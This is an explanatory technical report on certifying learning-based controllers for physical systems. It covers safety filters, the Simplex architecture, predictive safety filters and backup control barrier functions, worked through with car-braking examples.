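# Safety certification of learning-based controllers: backup controllers, probabilistic guarantees and the limits of simulation

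## What it means to certify a controller that learns

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Cruise control reads a car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules from equations and tuned them by hand. A learning-based controller is instead learned from data or by trial and error. On some tasks it outperforms a hand-designed one, but it comes with no assurance that the machine will stay within its physical limits. Safety certification of learning-based controllers is the set of methods for providing that assurance. Many of these methods leave the learned rule unchanged and check each command before it reaches the machine. A command goes through only if a simpler, trusted controller could still keep the machine safe afterwards.

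### A car learning to follow a road

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) has a simple example that can illustrate all the terms needed here. A simulated car must learn to track a weaving path along a narrow road. In each episode, a learning algorithm picks the settings of a driving rule, the car drives for a few seconds, and the algorithm scores the drive before picking new settings. The car must stay within one metre of the road's centre line throughout learning, including in the first episode, when the driving rule is little better than a guess.

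The *state* of the car is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment. Here there are six: two for position and one each for heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. The *input* is what the controller can choose, in this case a desired acceleration and a desired steering angle, ten times a second. The *dynamics* are the rule by which the present state and input produce the next state. A *disturbance* is whatever pushes the car off the course that the dynamics predict, such as a gust of wind. Together they give the equation

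x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where k counts the time steps, x is the state, u the input, f the dynamics and w the disturbance. Nobody knows f exactly for a real car. Engineers estimate it from recorded drives, and the error that remains often goes into w along with the wind, as it does in the tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

A *constraint* is a limit on the state or the input. The one-metre limit constrains the state. The car also cannot brake harder than 6 metres per second squared, accelerate harder than 2, or turn its wheels beyond a maximum angle. In symbols, x(k) must lie in a set X and u(k) in a set U at every step k.

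Model predictive control (MPC) handles such limits directly. At every time step, a computer uses a model of the dynamics to plan a sequence of perhaps thirty inputs that optimizes an objective while keeping the predicted states inside the constraints. It applies the first input, measures where the car is, and plans again. The constraints are part of the planning problem, so a plan that breaks them does not count as a solution. However, an engineer has to write the objective as a formula and tune it, which takes experience, and good driving may require planning much further ahead than the computer can manage in a tenth of a second.

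Reinforcement learning (RL) requires less preparation. A program tries inputs, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its control rule to collect more of it. Model-free RL does this without a model of the dynamics. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) applied it to lane following in a real car with a single camera. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control, so nobody had to write a formula for good driving. The methods in this report try to automate the safety driver's job.

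Reinforcement learning maximises a total or an average, which cannot establish that a limit holds at every step. Suppose a sixty-step episode is scored by summing the squared distances from the centre line, in metres, where lower is better. A car that stays half a metre off centre throughout scores 60 × 0.25 = 15. A car that holds the centre line for forty steps, then swerves smoothly out to 1.2 metres and back over the remaining twenty, scores about 11. The second car gets the better score even though it is the only one that left the lane.

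A heavier penalty for leaving the lane makes such outcomes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Many RL researchers go further and cap the expected total of violations, a formulation known as a constrained Markov decision process. If the cap is 0.1 violating steps per episode, a controller passes when it leaves the lane for one step in one of every ten episodes. It also passes when it leaves for ten steps in one of every hundred, which could mean a crash on a real road. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading strict guarantees for probabilistic or average ones, and say that model-free RL by itself provides no guarantee.

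### Safe now and safe later

Checking the constraints at each step is not enough to guarantee safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but no control input can prevent a collision.

The car's stopping distance determines where the real boundary lies. A car at speed v with maximum deceleration b needs v²/(2b) to stop. The simulated car above has a top speed of 19.8 metres per second and can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, so at top speed it needs about 33 metres (ignoring the short delay before the brakes take effect). At that speed, it is safe 40 metres from the wall but not 30 metres from it, though it is still on the road in both cases. If the only trusted controller brakes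 at half the maximum deceleration, the stopping distance doubles to about 65 metres and the car is no longer safe at 40 metres.

In control theory, an *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given control rule. A parked car with its brakes on is a simple example. A *safe set* consists of the states from which some available controller can keep the system within its constraints for all future time. It is usually smaller than the set of states that currently satisfy the constraints. Its size also depends on which controllers are available, so a car with weaker brakes can have a smaller safe set.

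The *backup controller* takes over when needed to keep the system within its constraints. It can be a fixed rule or a planned sequence of inputs, and it may perform badly in every other respect. A car's backup can brake to a stop. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup may fly a circle indefinitely, and a spacecraft's may coast on a safe orbit. Wabersich and colleagues observe that a short plan is often enough to show that a car can still slow down safely, while comfortable and foresighted driving requires a much longer one, so different controllers can handle the two tasks.

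A *safety filter* joins them. It passes a proposed input if it can show that input to be safe, and otherwise changes it as little as possible. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, give a definition for linear dynamics and bounded disturbances that captures the logic. Write S for the safe set, u_L for the learned controller's proposal and u_B for the backup input. Then, in the notation used here, the input that reaches the machine is

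- u_L(k), if u_L(k) lies in U and f(x(k), u_L(k)) + w lies in S for every possible disturbance w;
- u_B(k), otherwise.

If the car starts in S, the backup can keep it safe. The filter accepts a proposal only if the backup could still keep the car safe one step later. Otherwise, the backup replaces the proposal entirely. Other filters search for the safe input closest to the proposal, so they might slightly reduce a steering command that is slightly too large. If a computer plans a new backup at each step, the property that another plan will always exist is called recursive feasibility.

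The argument does not depend on where the proposal comes from, which could be a neural network or a human driver. Wabersich and Zeilinger compare their scheme to electronic stability control in ordinary cars. However, the argument relies heavily on f and on the assumed range of w. Hobbs and colleagues note that guarantees based on the model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from it.

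### From Simplex to safety filters

The practice of wrapping an untrusted controller in a trusted one began outside machine learning. In the 1990s a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was studying factories and defence systems that kept running outdated software because changing it was too risky. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted an improvement in yield and quality that had already worked on a pilot line, because the last attempt to modify the control code had brought the whole process down and the line manager did not want to try again.

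The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and follow the majority. But the copies share their design errors, and Sha and colleagues also point out an "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the new software is outvoted and changes nothing, however good it is, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new software makes the system fail.

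The group's alternative, the Simplex architecture, allows the redundant parts to differ. A simple old controller and a complex new one may issue quite different commands, provided both meet the safety requirements. In what became the standard arrangement, the complex controller runs the plant, a monitor watches the plant's state, and a simple safety controller takes over when that state nears the edge of the acceptable region. For one demonstration, the group had a personal computer balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran, even to introduce bugs. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under a committee that Sha chaired, describes the idea more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

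Simplex works the same way whether the complex controller is untrustworthy because of a programming error or because it is a neural network. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) cites unverified machine-learning algorithms as a reason such techniques are becoming more important. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the high-performance controller can be trained with reinforcement learning, and the decision module also returns control to it once the vehicle is safe and stable again.

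In the classical Simplex architecture, engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each system, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out, and someone must prove beforehand that the safety controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the need for that proof by checking the backup's commands while the system runs. Abrupt switching can also wear out actuators and disturb passengers, for example when a car can intervene only by braking fully.

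Meanwhile, control theorists developed "safety frameworks" for learning, which combine a safe set with a safety controller that intervenes only when an input would take the state out of that set. Some of these frameworks compute the largest possible safe set in advance, which becomes infeasible as the number of state variables grows. Wabersich and Zeilinger skipped this calculation. Their filter uses MPC's planning methods to search for one backup trajectory at a time, starting from the state the car is about to reach. It keeps Simplex's division of labour, but it needs no explicit description of the states in which the learned controller may act, and it can intervene as little as the situation allows.

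### Two meanings of "certified"

In control theory, a certificate covers one input at one moment. Wabersich and colleagues call a proposed input "certified as safe" at a given time and state if their safety policy passes it unchanged and the policy keeps the system within its constraints. A computer produces this certificate, and the next input, a tenth of a second later, needs its own. Each certificate depends on a model, a list of constraints and assumptions about the disturbance. When the model is learned, the certificate holds with a certain probability, and the constraints become chance constraints.

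Safety engineers and regulators use "certification" to mean the approval of a product. Hobbs and colleagues define it as determining whether a system meets the criteria or standards for systems of its kind. They distinguish it from verification ("Did we build the system right?"), validation ("Did we build the right system?") and assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system works as intended. Certification in this sense has to cover sensors, software faults, maintenance and the people who use the system. In commercial aviation, no failure with a probability above one in a billion may compromise safety. The UN's vehicle rules serve a similar purpose for road vehicles in many countries.

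Most confusion about certification comes from conflating a mathematical proof with official approval. A paper on "safety certification" for a learned driving controller proves a theorem about inputs, but a hurried reader may conclude that someone has found the car fit for the road. The car can be unfit even if the theorem is correct, because the model left out ice or the camera detected a lane marking that wasn't there. Approval doesn't imply a theorem either, since authorities approved cars for decades without anyone computing a safe set for them.

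The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter around a human pilot. When the projected recovery path meets the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its developers ranked preventing collisions last among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this ordering was critical to the system's acceptance. A theorem about safe sets helps with preventing collisions, but the higher-ranked requirements deal with matters like aerial refuelling, landings, failed subsystems and the pilot's ability to turn the system off.

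A certificate is still connected to approval, and this connection explains much of the interest in filters. An authority that trusts the filter does not need to examine the learned controller as deeply, and engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the safety verification. Hobbs and colleagues call this a near-term path to certification in the regulator's sense, but they add that a filter is no substitute for some confidence in the controller behind it.

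### Four kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence can help someone decide whether such a car is safe enough. A proof can show whether the constraints must hold, or hold with a stated probability, if the model and the other assumptions are true. A controlled experiment, on a computer or on hardware, can show whether the method works as the proof predicts, and how much it reduces performance, under conditions the experimenter has chosen. Simulation of the whole vehicle, with its sensors, software and surrounding traffic, can show how the complete system would behave in far more situations than anyone could stage on a road, to the extent that the simulator resembles the road. A service record can show how often vehicles of a given kind have come to harm or caused it in the places and conditions where they have driven.

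## Proofs with a planned backup trajectory

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter searches for a complete backup plan that starts from the car's current state and ends somewhere the car can stay safely forever. They named this approach model predictive safety certification, and later versions are called predictive safety filters. The proof is short, and it is easiest to follow for a car whose dynamics f the engineers know exactly, with no disturbance.

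### The planning problem

At every time step k, the computer measures the state x(k), receives the learned controller's proposal u_L(k), and looks for a sequence of N inputs u_0, u_1, …, u_{N−1}. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, state the problem as follows. Minimise the distance ‖u_L(k) − u_0‖, subject to

- x_0 = x(k), so the plan starts where the car is;
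- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, …, N−1, so the plan obeys the dynamics;
- x_i lies in X and u_i lies in U for i = 0, …, N−1, so the plan respects the constraints;
- x_N lies in S_f, so the plan ends in the terminal set.

The planning horizon is N. The terminal set S_f is an invariant set inside X, with a terminal controller κ_f that keeps the system in S_f using only inputs from U. For a car, S_f can be the set of states in which it is stopped on the road, and κ_f keeps the brakes on.

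As in ordinary MPC, the filter applies only u_0 and then plans again. If a safe plan begins with the input that the learned controller proposed, the minimum distance is zero and the filter passes the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the closest input that does begin a safe plan. The objective depends only on u_0, so the rest of the plan can be an emergency stop as harsh as the brakes permit, which the car will usually not carry out.

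### Why there is always a next plan

Suppose the problem has a solution at step k, with inputs u_0*, …, u_{N−1}* and states x_0*, …, x_N*. The filter applies u_0*. Because the model is exact, the car reaches the predicted state, so x(k+1) = x_1*.

A plan for step k+1 can now be built out of the old one. Drop the first input, which the car has already used, and append the terminal controller's input at the end:

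u_1*, u_2*, …, u_{N−1}*, κ_f(x_N*)

This sequence meets every requirement of the new problem:

- It starts in the right place, because the car is at x_1*.
- The states x_1* to x_{N−1}* lie in X and the inputs u_1* to u_{N−1}* lie in U, because the old plan had to satisfy the same limits.
- The state x_N* lies in X because S_f is part of X, and κ_f(x_N*) lies in U because the terminal controller uses only permitted inputs.
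- The new final state, f(x_N*, κ_f(x_N*)), lies in S_f because κ_f never takes the system out of S_f.

So the problem has at least one solution at step k+1. By the same argument, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility. Each problem requires the present state to lie in X and the applied input to lie in U, so the car never breaks a limit. The engineers only have to make sure that a solution exists at the start.

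The plan built above only shows that the computer's search has at least one solution. The filter does not have to use that plan, and the computer may find another whose first input is closer to the new proposal.

The controller can also fall back on the old plan when a computation fails or runs late. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) proves that a controller can follow the unused part of a certified plan until all N inputs are gone. The system is then in the terminal set, and the terminal controller takes over. With thirty inputs and ten decisions a second, one successful computation provides inputs for the next three seconds, and the terminal controller can run indefinitely after that.

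### A safe set that nobody writes down

The safe set of this filter is the set of states from which the planning problem has a solution. The proof shows that the filter never lets the system leave this set. The computer tests one state at a time by trying to find a plan from it, and no one ever computes the shape of the whole set.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the classical way to compute a safe set in advance, starts from the states that violate the constraints and works backwards, usually on a grid, to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable. A grid with 100 points per variable has 100 million points for a system with four state variables and a trillion for the six-variable car of the previous section. Wabersich and Zeilinger put the practical limit for such calculations at three or four variables. However, the method comes close to finding the largest possible safe set,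 and Schoellig and colleagues point out that a filter needs very little computation to use the finished result. Predictive filters do the work while the car is driving instead of at the design stage. With linear dynamics and limits in the form of linear inequalities, each planning problem is a quadratic program, which solvers handle reliably. With nonlinear dynamics, the problem is generally nonconvex, and a solver can miss a plan that exists.

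The terminal set S_f can be small and simple because the safe set also includes every state that can reach S_f within N steps without breaking a limit. A longer horizon therefore gives a larger safe set. Didier and Zeilinger (2024) note in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* that the filter recovers the largest possible safe set as N grows without bound. A related family of methods simulates one fixed backup rule instead of searching over plans, which takes less computation but can certify fewer states.

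### A car approaching an obstacle

A car drives at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 20.5 metres ahead. It can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and the controller updates its command ten times a second. The terminal set contains the states in which the car has stopped short of the obstacle.

Braking fully from 15 metres per second takes 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres, so the car can stop with 1.75 metres to spare. The learned controller outputs an acceleration of +2 metres per second squared. If the car applied this input for a tenth of a second, it would cover 1.51 metres, reach 15.2 metres per second and then need another 19.25 metres to stop. The total of about 20.76 metres exceeds the 20.5 metres available, so no safe plan begins with this input.

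The filter therefore looks for the largest acceleration a that still fits:

15 × 0.1 + ½ × a × 0.1² + (15 + 0.1a)²/12 = 20.5

The solution is a ≈ 0.98. The car may speed up towards the obstacle, at about half the requested rate.

The safety device permits this because it is designed to interfere as little as possible. A tenth of a second later, the car is travelling at 15.1 metres per second, and its stopping distance equals the remaining distance of just under 19 metres. Full braking is now the only safe input left, whatever the learned controller proposes, and the car stops with its bumper at the obstacle.

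Passengers would prefer a filter that acts earlier. A *control barrier function* makes this possible by assigning each state a number indicating how far it is from the edge of a safe set. The filter then limits how quickly that number can fall. In the example, the natural choice for this number is the spare distance, which is 1.75 metres. A rule that let each step use up at most half of the spare distance would have made the car brake immediately at about 2.5 metres per second squared. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter of this kind for industrial systems, with a single parameter that sets how early it intervenes.

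The horizon matters as much as the distance. Twenty steps last two seconds, in which the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 2 × 6 = 12 metres per second. A 20-step plan that must end at a standstill therefore cannot start at a higher speed. At 15 metres per second the problem has no solution, even if the nearest obstacle is a kilometre away. With 25 steps, the only solution is full braking throughout. The filter can allow the slight acceleration calculated above only with at least 27 steps. Shortening the horizon to save computing time thus lowers the car's top certified speed.

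### Bounded disturbances and the tube

The proof used the exactness of the model once, when it placed the car at x_1*. A real car arrives somewhere nearby. Wabersich and Zeilinger's paper on linear systems deals with this for dynamics of the form

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k)

where A and B are fixed matrices and the disturbance w can be anything within a known, bounded set W. A nonlinear system also fits this description, provided that its true next state never differs from the linear prediction by more than W allows, for any permitted state and input. (Noise without a bound needs the probabilistic methods of a later section.)

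The filter plans for an imaginary copy of the system that no disturbance touches, with states z and inputs v. A simple feedback rule pulls the real system towards the copy:

u = v + K(x − z)

The matrix K sets the strength of the feedback. Subtracting one system from the other shows that the gap e = x − z follows e(k+1) = (A + BK)e(k) + w(k). If K makes the gap shrink when there are no disturbances, the disturbances cannot drive it beyond some bounded set, written Ω. Suppose the feedback halves a car's sideways gap at every step and a gust adds at most 10 centimetres. A gap of 20 centimetres becomes at most 10 + 10 = 20 centimetres, so a gap that starts within 20 centimetres stays there. The tube is the planned path with Ω drawn around each point.

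The planner has to leave room for the tube. If the lane allows one metre on either side of the centre line, the copy may use only 80 centimetres. The copy must also leave some steering and braking unused so that the feedback can make corrections, and it must end far enough inside the terminal set to leave room for the tube. Its starting state is less constrained than before, since it can be anywhere within Ω of the real state.

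With these changes the earlier proof carries over. At step k+1 the real state lies within Ω of z_1*, so the copy can start at z_1*, follow the rest of the old plan, and then apply one input from a terminal controller that keeps it inside its own, tightened terminal set. Wabersich and Zeilinger conclude that the states with a solution form a robust invariant set, meaning no disturbance in W can push the system out of it. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) relaxes this requirement by letting the backup leave the safe set temporarily, provided it respects the constraints and returns within N steps under every possible disturbance. The same backup is then available again.

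### Growing the terminal set from earlier plans

A small terminal set makes a filter cautious, as the 12-metre-per-second limit showed. Wabersich and Zeilinger found a way to enlarge the set while the system runs. They first relax the requirements on the terminal set S_f, which can be any safe set, even one that the system may leave, as long as a known controller then keeps the system within the constraints.

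The last line of the recursive feasibility proof fails under this weaker requirement, because the appended input might take the system out of S_f. The planning problem can then have no solution at some step even though the system is safe. The filter therefore stores its most recent successful plan. If it can't find a new one, it follows the stored plan, using the feedback K to correct for disturbances, and switches to the terminal controller if the plan runs out. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) gets the same effect by solving the problem again with a horizon that shrinks by one at each failure. It also restricts plans to states and inputs where the model is reliable.

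Any collection of states already known to be safe can now serve as the terminal set, including states from which the filter itself has found a plan. The set can also include the states between them if the dynamics are linear and the limits form convex sets. Averaging the inputs of two plans at each step then also averages their paths, and the averaged path stays within the limits. The averaged inputs are therefore a valid plan from the midpoint of the two starting states. The same holds for any other weighted average, so the whole convex hull of the earlier states (the smallest convex set that contains them) is safe.

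In Wabersich and Zeilinger's demonstration with a horizon of 10 steps, the terminal set was initially just the set Ω around the resting position. After 115 time steps, it covered a significant portion of the state space. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) contains a similar construction for an adaptive version of the filter.

For the braking car, if the terminal set contains only states at rest, a 20-step plan can certify speeds up to 12 metres per second. Once the filter has collected enough states at up to that speed with room to stop, a plan may end in one of them instead. Twenty steps are then enough to certify 24 metres per second, if there is enough road, and the computer does no more planning per step than before. The argument fails when the car can swerve, because if one plan passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the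 right, their average runs into it.

### Estimating the tube from data

All of this requires Ω, which depends on disturbances that nobody has listed. Wabersich and Zeilinger estimate Ω from recorded data by *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a requirement over infinitely many cases with the same requirement over a finite sample. Each recorded transition gives one disturbance, the difference between the measured next state and the one the linear model predicts. They then compute the smallest ellipsoid that is invariant under every disturbance in the sample, because a smaller ellipsoid leaves more room for planning.

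A theorem on such problems limits how often a new disturbance can break the requirement. For a system with n state variables, let m = (n² + n)/2 + 1. With M samples, the chance that a fresh disturbance breaks the requirement is at most ε, with confidence of at least

1 − Σ (M choose i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(M−i), summed over i = 0, …, m − 1

There are two probabilities here. ε concerns future disturbances, while the confidence concerns the luck of the sample.

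They tried this on a simulated weight on a spring and damper, using a model whose parameters were 20% off. From 600 recorded transitions they computed a tube that, by their account, meets the requirement with probability 0.97. For two state variables m is 4, and the formula gives more than 99.99% confidence that at most 3% of new disturbances would violate the requirement. The filter then checked an input signal made of two sine waves, meant to produce informative measurements, and changed it only near the edge of the safe set. Without the filter, the same signal violated the limits within the first few steps.

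With their published matrices, the tube extends about 0.15 either way in position and 0.29 in velocity. This narrows the planned copy's velocity limits from −0.4 and 1 to about −0.11 and 0.71. The feedback takes up about 1.4 of the 2.5 units of force available in each direction, which leaves the planner about 1.1, less than half of what it would otherwise have.

The robust proof assumes that no disturbance ever breaks the requirement, so even a 3% rate matters at ten decisions a second. A break does not mean that the weight hits a limit, because the gap is usually well inside the tube. But the 3% comes from 600 transitions with states and inputs chosen uniformly at random, and the "disturbance" here is mostly model error, which varies with the state and the input. A learned controller that spends its time where the model is worst could meet such disturbances far more often. Uniform samples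 are also hard to collect on a real machine, because someone has to drive it near its limits before any filter exists to protect it.

### When no plan exists

If the model or the assumed disturbances are slightly wrong, the filter's planning problem can have no solution. Suppose the brakes of the car in the example deliver 5.9 metres per second squared instead of 6. The filter allows the slight acceleration and then orders full braking. One step later, the car is 2.5 centimetres too close to stop in time, even if the brakes delivered the 6 metres per second squared that the model assumes. The planning problem now has no solution, so the solver returns no input. The stored plan still calls for full braking, but a car that follows this plan reaches the obstacle at about 2 metres per second. *Recursive feasibility* raises the same concern about a car's anti-lock brakes or stability control,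 where a planning problem with no solution would leave the system without a command when it most needs one.

Engineers often respond by softening the constraints. Each limit on the state gets a *slack*, an amount by which the plan may exceed it. The limits on the inputs stay hard because they are physical, like the maximum force of the brakes. The computer first finds the smallest total slack with which some plan exists, then runs the filter with the limits loosened by that much. The slack is zero inside the original safe set, so the filter behaves as before there, and it still has a plan to follow outside the set.

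However, Wabersich and Zeilinger show in the 2021 paper that ordinary softening does not guarantee that the system will return within its limits. Suppose the best available plan crosses a lane limit by 10 centimetres at its fifth step. One step later, the shifted plan crosses the limit by the same 10 centimetres at its fourth step, so the total slack has not fallen. The computer might then choose another plan with the same total slack and a later violation, and nothing in the problem prevents it from doing this repeatedly.

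Their remedy has two parts. The limits become slightly stricter with each step into the future, so when a plan moves forward by one step, every state in it faces a looser limit than before. If the limits tighten by one centimetre per step, the 10 centimetres of slack become 9. The terminal set also gets a control barrier function h_f that extends beyond its edge. In this version h_f is positive outside S_f, and from every state in a surrounding region some input makes it smaller. The car can therefore make progress even when the horizon is too short to reach S_f. The computer minimises

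h_PB(x) = α·ξ_N + ‖ξ_0‖ + ‖ξ_1‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖

where ξ_i is the slack at step i, ξ_N is the slack on the terminal condition and α is a weight. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if α is large enough, h_PB is itself a control barrier function. It is zero on a slightly reduced version of the original safe set and can be made to fall at every step from any other state in a larger region around it. The filter enforces that fall, so the state converges to the safe set, much as a ball with friction settles at the bottom of a bowl. They call h_PB a *predictive control barrier function*.

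One of their simulations used a car travelling at about 5 metres per second that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line. The horizon was 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. They started the car from extreme points of the region covered by the theorem, outside the permitted limits, and every run they show returned to the safe set. That set reaches the lateral limits only for cars that are not heading outwards, which makes physical sense.

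The theorem guarantees that the car converges back to within its limits, but it gives no deadline and assumes that nothing else disturbs the car. The car may violate those limits in the meantime, which is acceptable when the limit is a lane marking with some margin behind it. Soft constraints make no difference for the car with weak brakes, since full braking was already the best response and the obstacle does not move. They are useful where a small violation is recoverable, and engineers have to set the limits so that the system can recover.

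Wabersich and Zeilinger also suggest using h_PB, which measures danger continuously, as a training signal for a learned controller. The size of a filter's corrections is a poor signal because it can jump from one state to the next and need not reflect how serious the danger was. Didier and Zeilinger say the method's main drawback is that it must solve two planning problems at every step, which takes a lot of computation. They fit an explicit approximation to h_PB in advance, so that a single function evaluation can certify an input, and tested it on simulated miniature race cars. They also prove that the original method tolerates small disturbances, and that errors in the approximation weaken the guarantee in proportion to their size. *A multiobjective approach to robust predictive control barrier functions for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2025) builds the disturbances into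 the planning problem itself. Its controller must improve on a value calculated from the previous step's plan, but can pursue another goal, such as completing a lane change, as long as it meets that requirement.

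## Proofs with a fixed backup controller

A planned backup requires a search at every time step, and the search can fail. An engineer can instead fix the backup in advance by choosing one control rule, such as "brake at 3 metres per second squared until the car stops", and a small invariant set for it, such as the states in which the car is parked on the road. To test a state, the computer simulates the rule from that state for T seconds. The state is safe if the simulated run stays within every limit and ends in the small set.

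### The implicit safe set

The literature on this method treats time as continuous and writes the dynamics as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

Here f describes how the state changes without any input, and g describes the effect of the input, which enters linearly. A function h encodes the constraint, with h(x) ≥ 0 whenever the state is within its limits. For a car approaching an obstacle, h can simply be the remaining distance. The backup law is k_b. The backup set C_B consists of the states with h_b(x) ≥ 0, for a second function h_b. All of C_B must lie within the limits, and k_b must keep the system in it. Finally, φ(τ, x) is the state that the simulated run reaches after τ seconds if it starts from x. The *implicit safe set* is then

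C_I = { x : h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for every τ from 0 to T, and h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0 }

It is implicit because there is usually no formula for its shape, only a test for one state at a time. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, prove the two facts that make it useful:

- C_I contains the backup set. A run that starts in C_B never leaves it, and all of C_B is within the limits, so the run passes the test.
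- C_I is invariant under the backup law. Suppose the system starts in C_I and follows the backup law for s seconds. A new simulated run from there retraces what is left of the old run and continues for another s seconds. The retraced part respects the limits because the old run did. The old run was in C_B at time T and the backup law never leaves C_B, so the extra part also respects the limits and ends in C_B.

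This argument replaces the shifted-plan argument of the previous section. Because the backup controller is fixed, there is no search whose recursive feasibility must be proved.

### The safe set belongs to the backup controller

If its backup law brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the same car travelling at 15 metres per second needs 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres to stop, against 18.75 metres with full braking. At 30 metres from the obstacle, the car is therefore outside C_I. It counts as "unsafe" only because this backup law cannot stop it in time from that state, although full braking would stop it with more than 11 metres to spare.

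The gentle law also needs a longer simulation because it takes five seconds to stop the car, twice as long as full braking. A horizon of 2.5 seconds would certify speeds only up to 7.5 metres per second, while a horizon of six seconds is enough for speeds up to 18 metres per second.

There are still good reasons to choose a gentle backup. At the edge of C_I the car only has to brake at 3 metres per second squared, so an intervention feels like ordinary driving. The unused half of the braking force is also a reserve for a wet road. (The example treats a stopped car as safe, which is not always true in traffic.)

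The simplest filter for this set is a Simplex switch, which changes abruptly to the backup law when a proposed input would take the car out of C_I. Control barrier functions make the intervention gradual.

### Control barrier functions

In the usual convention, a control barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The limit on how quickly it can fall is

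dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, which lets h fall by at most a fixed proportion per second. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt), which never reaches zero. On the edge itself, the right-hand side is zero, so h cannot fall at all.

For a car with full braking of 6 metres per second squared, a suitable h is the spare distance, d − v²/12, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. If the car accelerates at a, the spare distance changes at the rate −v − va/6, and the condition becomes

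a ≤ 6(γh/v − 1)

At 15 metres per second and 20.5 metres from the obstacle, h is 1.75 metres. With γ = 5 per second, the car must brake at no less than 2.5 metres per second squared, which matches the half-per-step rule of the previous section. With γ = 1 per second, it must already brake at no less than 5.3 metres per second squared.

Among the inputs that satisfy the condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. The condition is a linear inequality in u because u enters the dynamics linearly. The filter therefore solves a quadratic program even when f and g are highly nonlinear, whereas a planned filter has to solve a nonconvex problem for such dynamics.

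A function h is a control barrier function only if, at every state in the set, some *permitted* input satisfies the condition. Many sensible functions fail this test. Suppose engineers adopt a two-second rule for the distance to the obstacle and set h = d − 2v. At 15 metres per second and 30 metres away, h is zero and must not fall. Its rate of change is −v − 2a, so the car has to brake at 7.5 metres per second squared, but the brakes deliver only 6, and the filter's problem has no solution. Even with full braking, the car would break the rule by up to 0.75 metres before h began to rise. This h meets the condition only at speeds up to 12 metres per second.

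*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general difficulty with bounded inputs. Some states satisfy the constraint but have no allowed input that satisfies the barrier condition. The spare distance avoids the problem because its formula already includes the braking limit. Such formulas are hard to find for a car that also steers or for a drone.

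### How the backup supplies a permitted input

Every state in C_I has at least one permitted input that keeps the system in C_I, which is the input of the backup law. *Backup control barrier functions* use this by applying the barrier condition to every point of the simulated run instead of only to the present state. The present input changes the present state, and this shifts the whole run. By the chain rule, the condition is

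∇h(φ(τ, x)) Φ(τ, x) (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(φ(τ, x))) for every τ from 0 to T

with a similar condition on h_b at the end of the run. Here ∇h is the gradient of h. The matrix Φ(τ, x) is the *sensitivity* of the run, which gives the change in each state variable at time τ per unit of change in each variable now.

For the gently braking car, the predicted distance after τ seconds is d − vτ + 1.5τ², until the car stops. An extra metre per second now puts the car τ metres closer at time τ, so the sensitivity of distance to speed is −τ. The condition is therefore

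−v − τa ≥ −γ(d − vτ + 1.5τ²)

If the vehicle starts 40 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second, the run ends after five seconds, 2.5 metres short of the obstacle. With γ = 1, the condition for that final point requires braking of at least 2.5 metres per second squared.

However, the backup law can violate these inequalities. If the same car starts 37.5 metres away, exactly on the edge of C_I, the backup run comes to rest at the obstacle. After 4.9 seconds of that run, the car is 1.5 centimetres away and closing at 30 centimetres per second. With γ = 1, the inequality for that point lets the predicted distance fall by at most 1.5 centimetres per second, so the backup law violates it. If the car's brakes could deliver only 3 metres per second squared, no permitted input would satisfy every inequality, even though the car can stop in time. A differently shaped α would solve the problem,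 but an engineer has to find it. Rabiee and Hoagg object more generally that the original version of the method does not guarantee that its optimisation has a solution.

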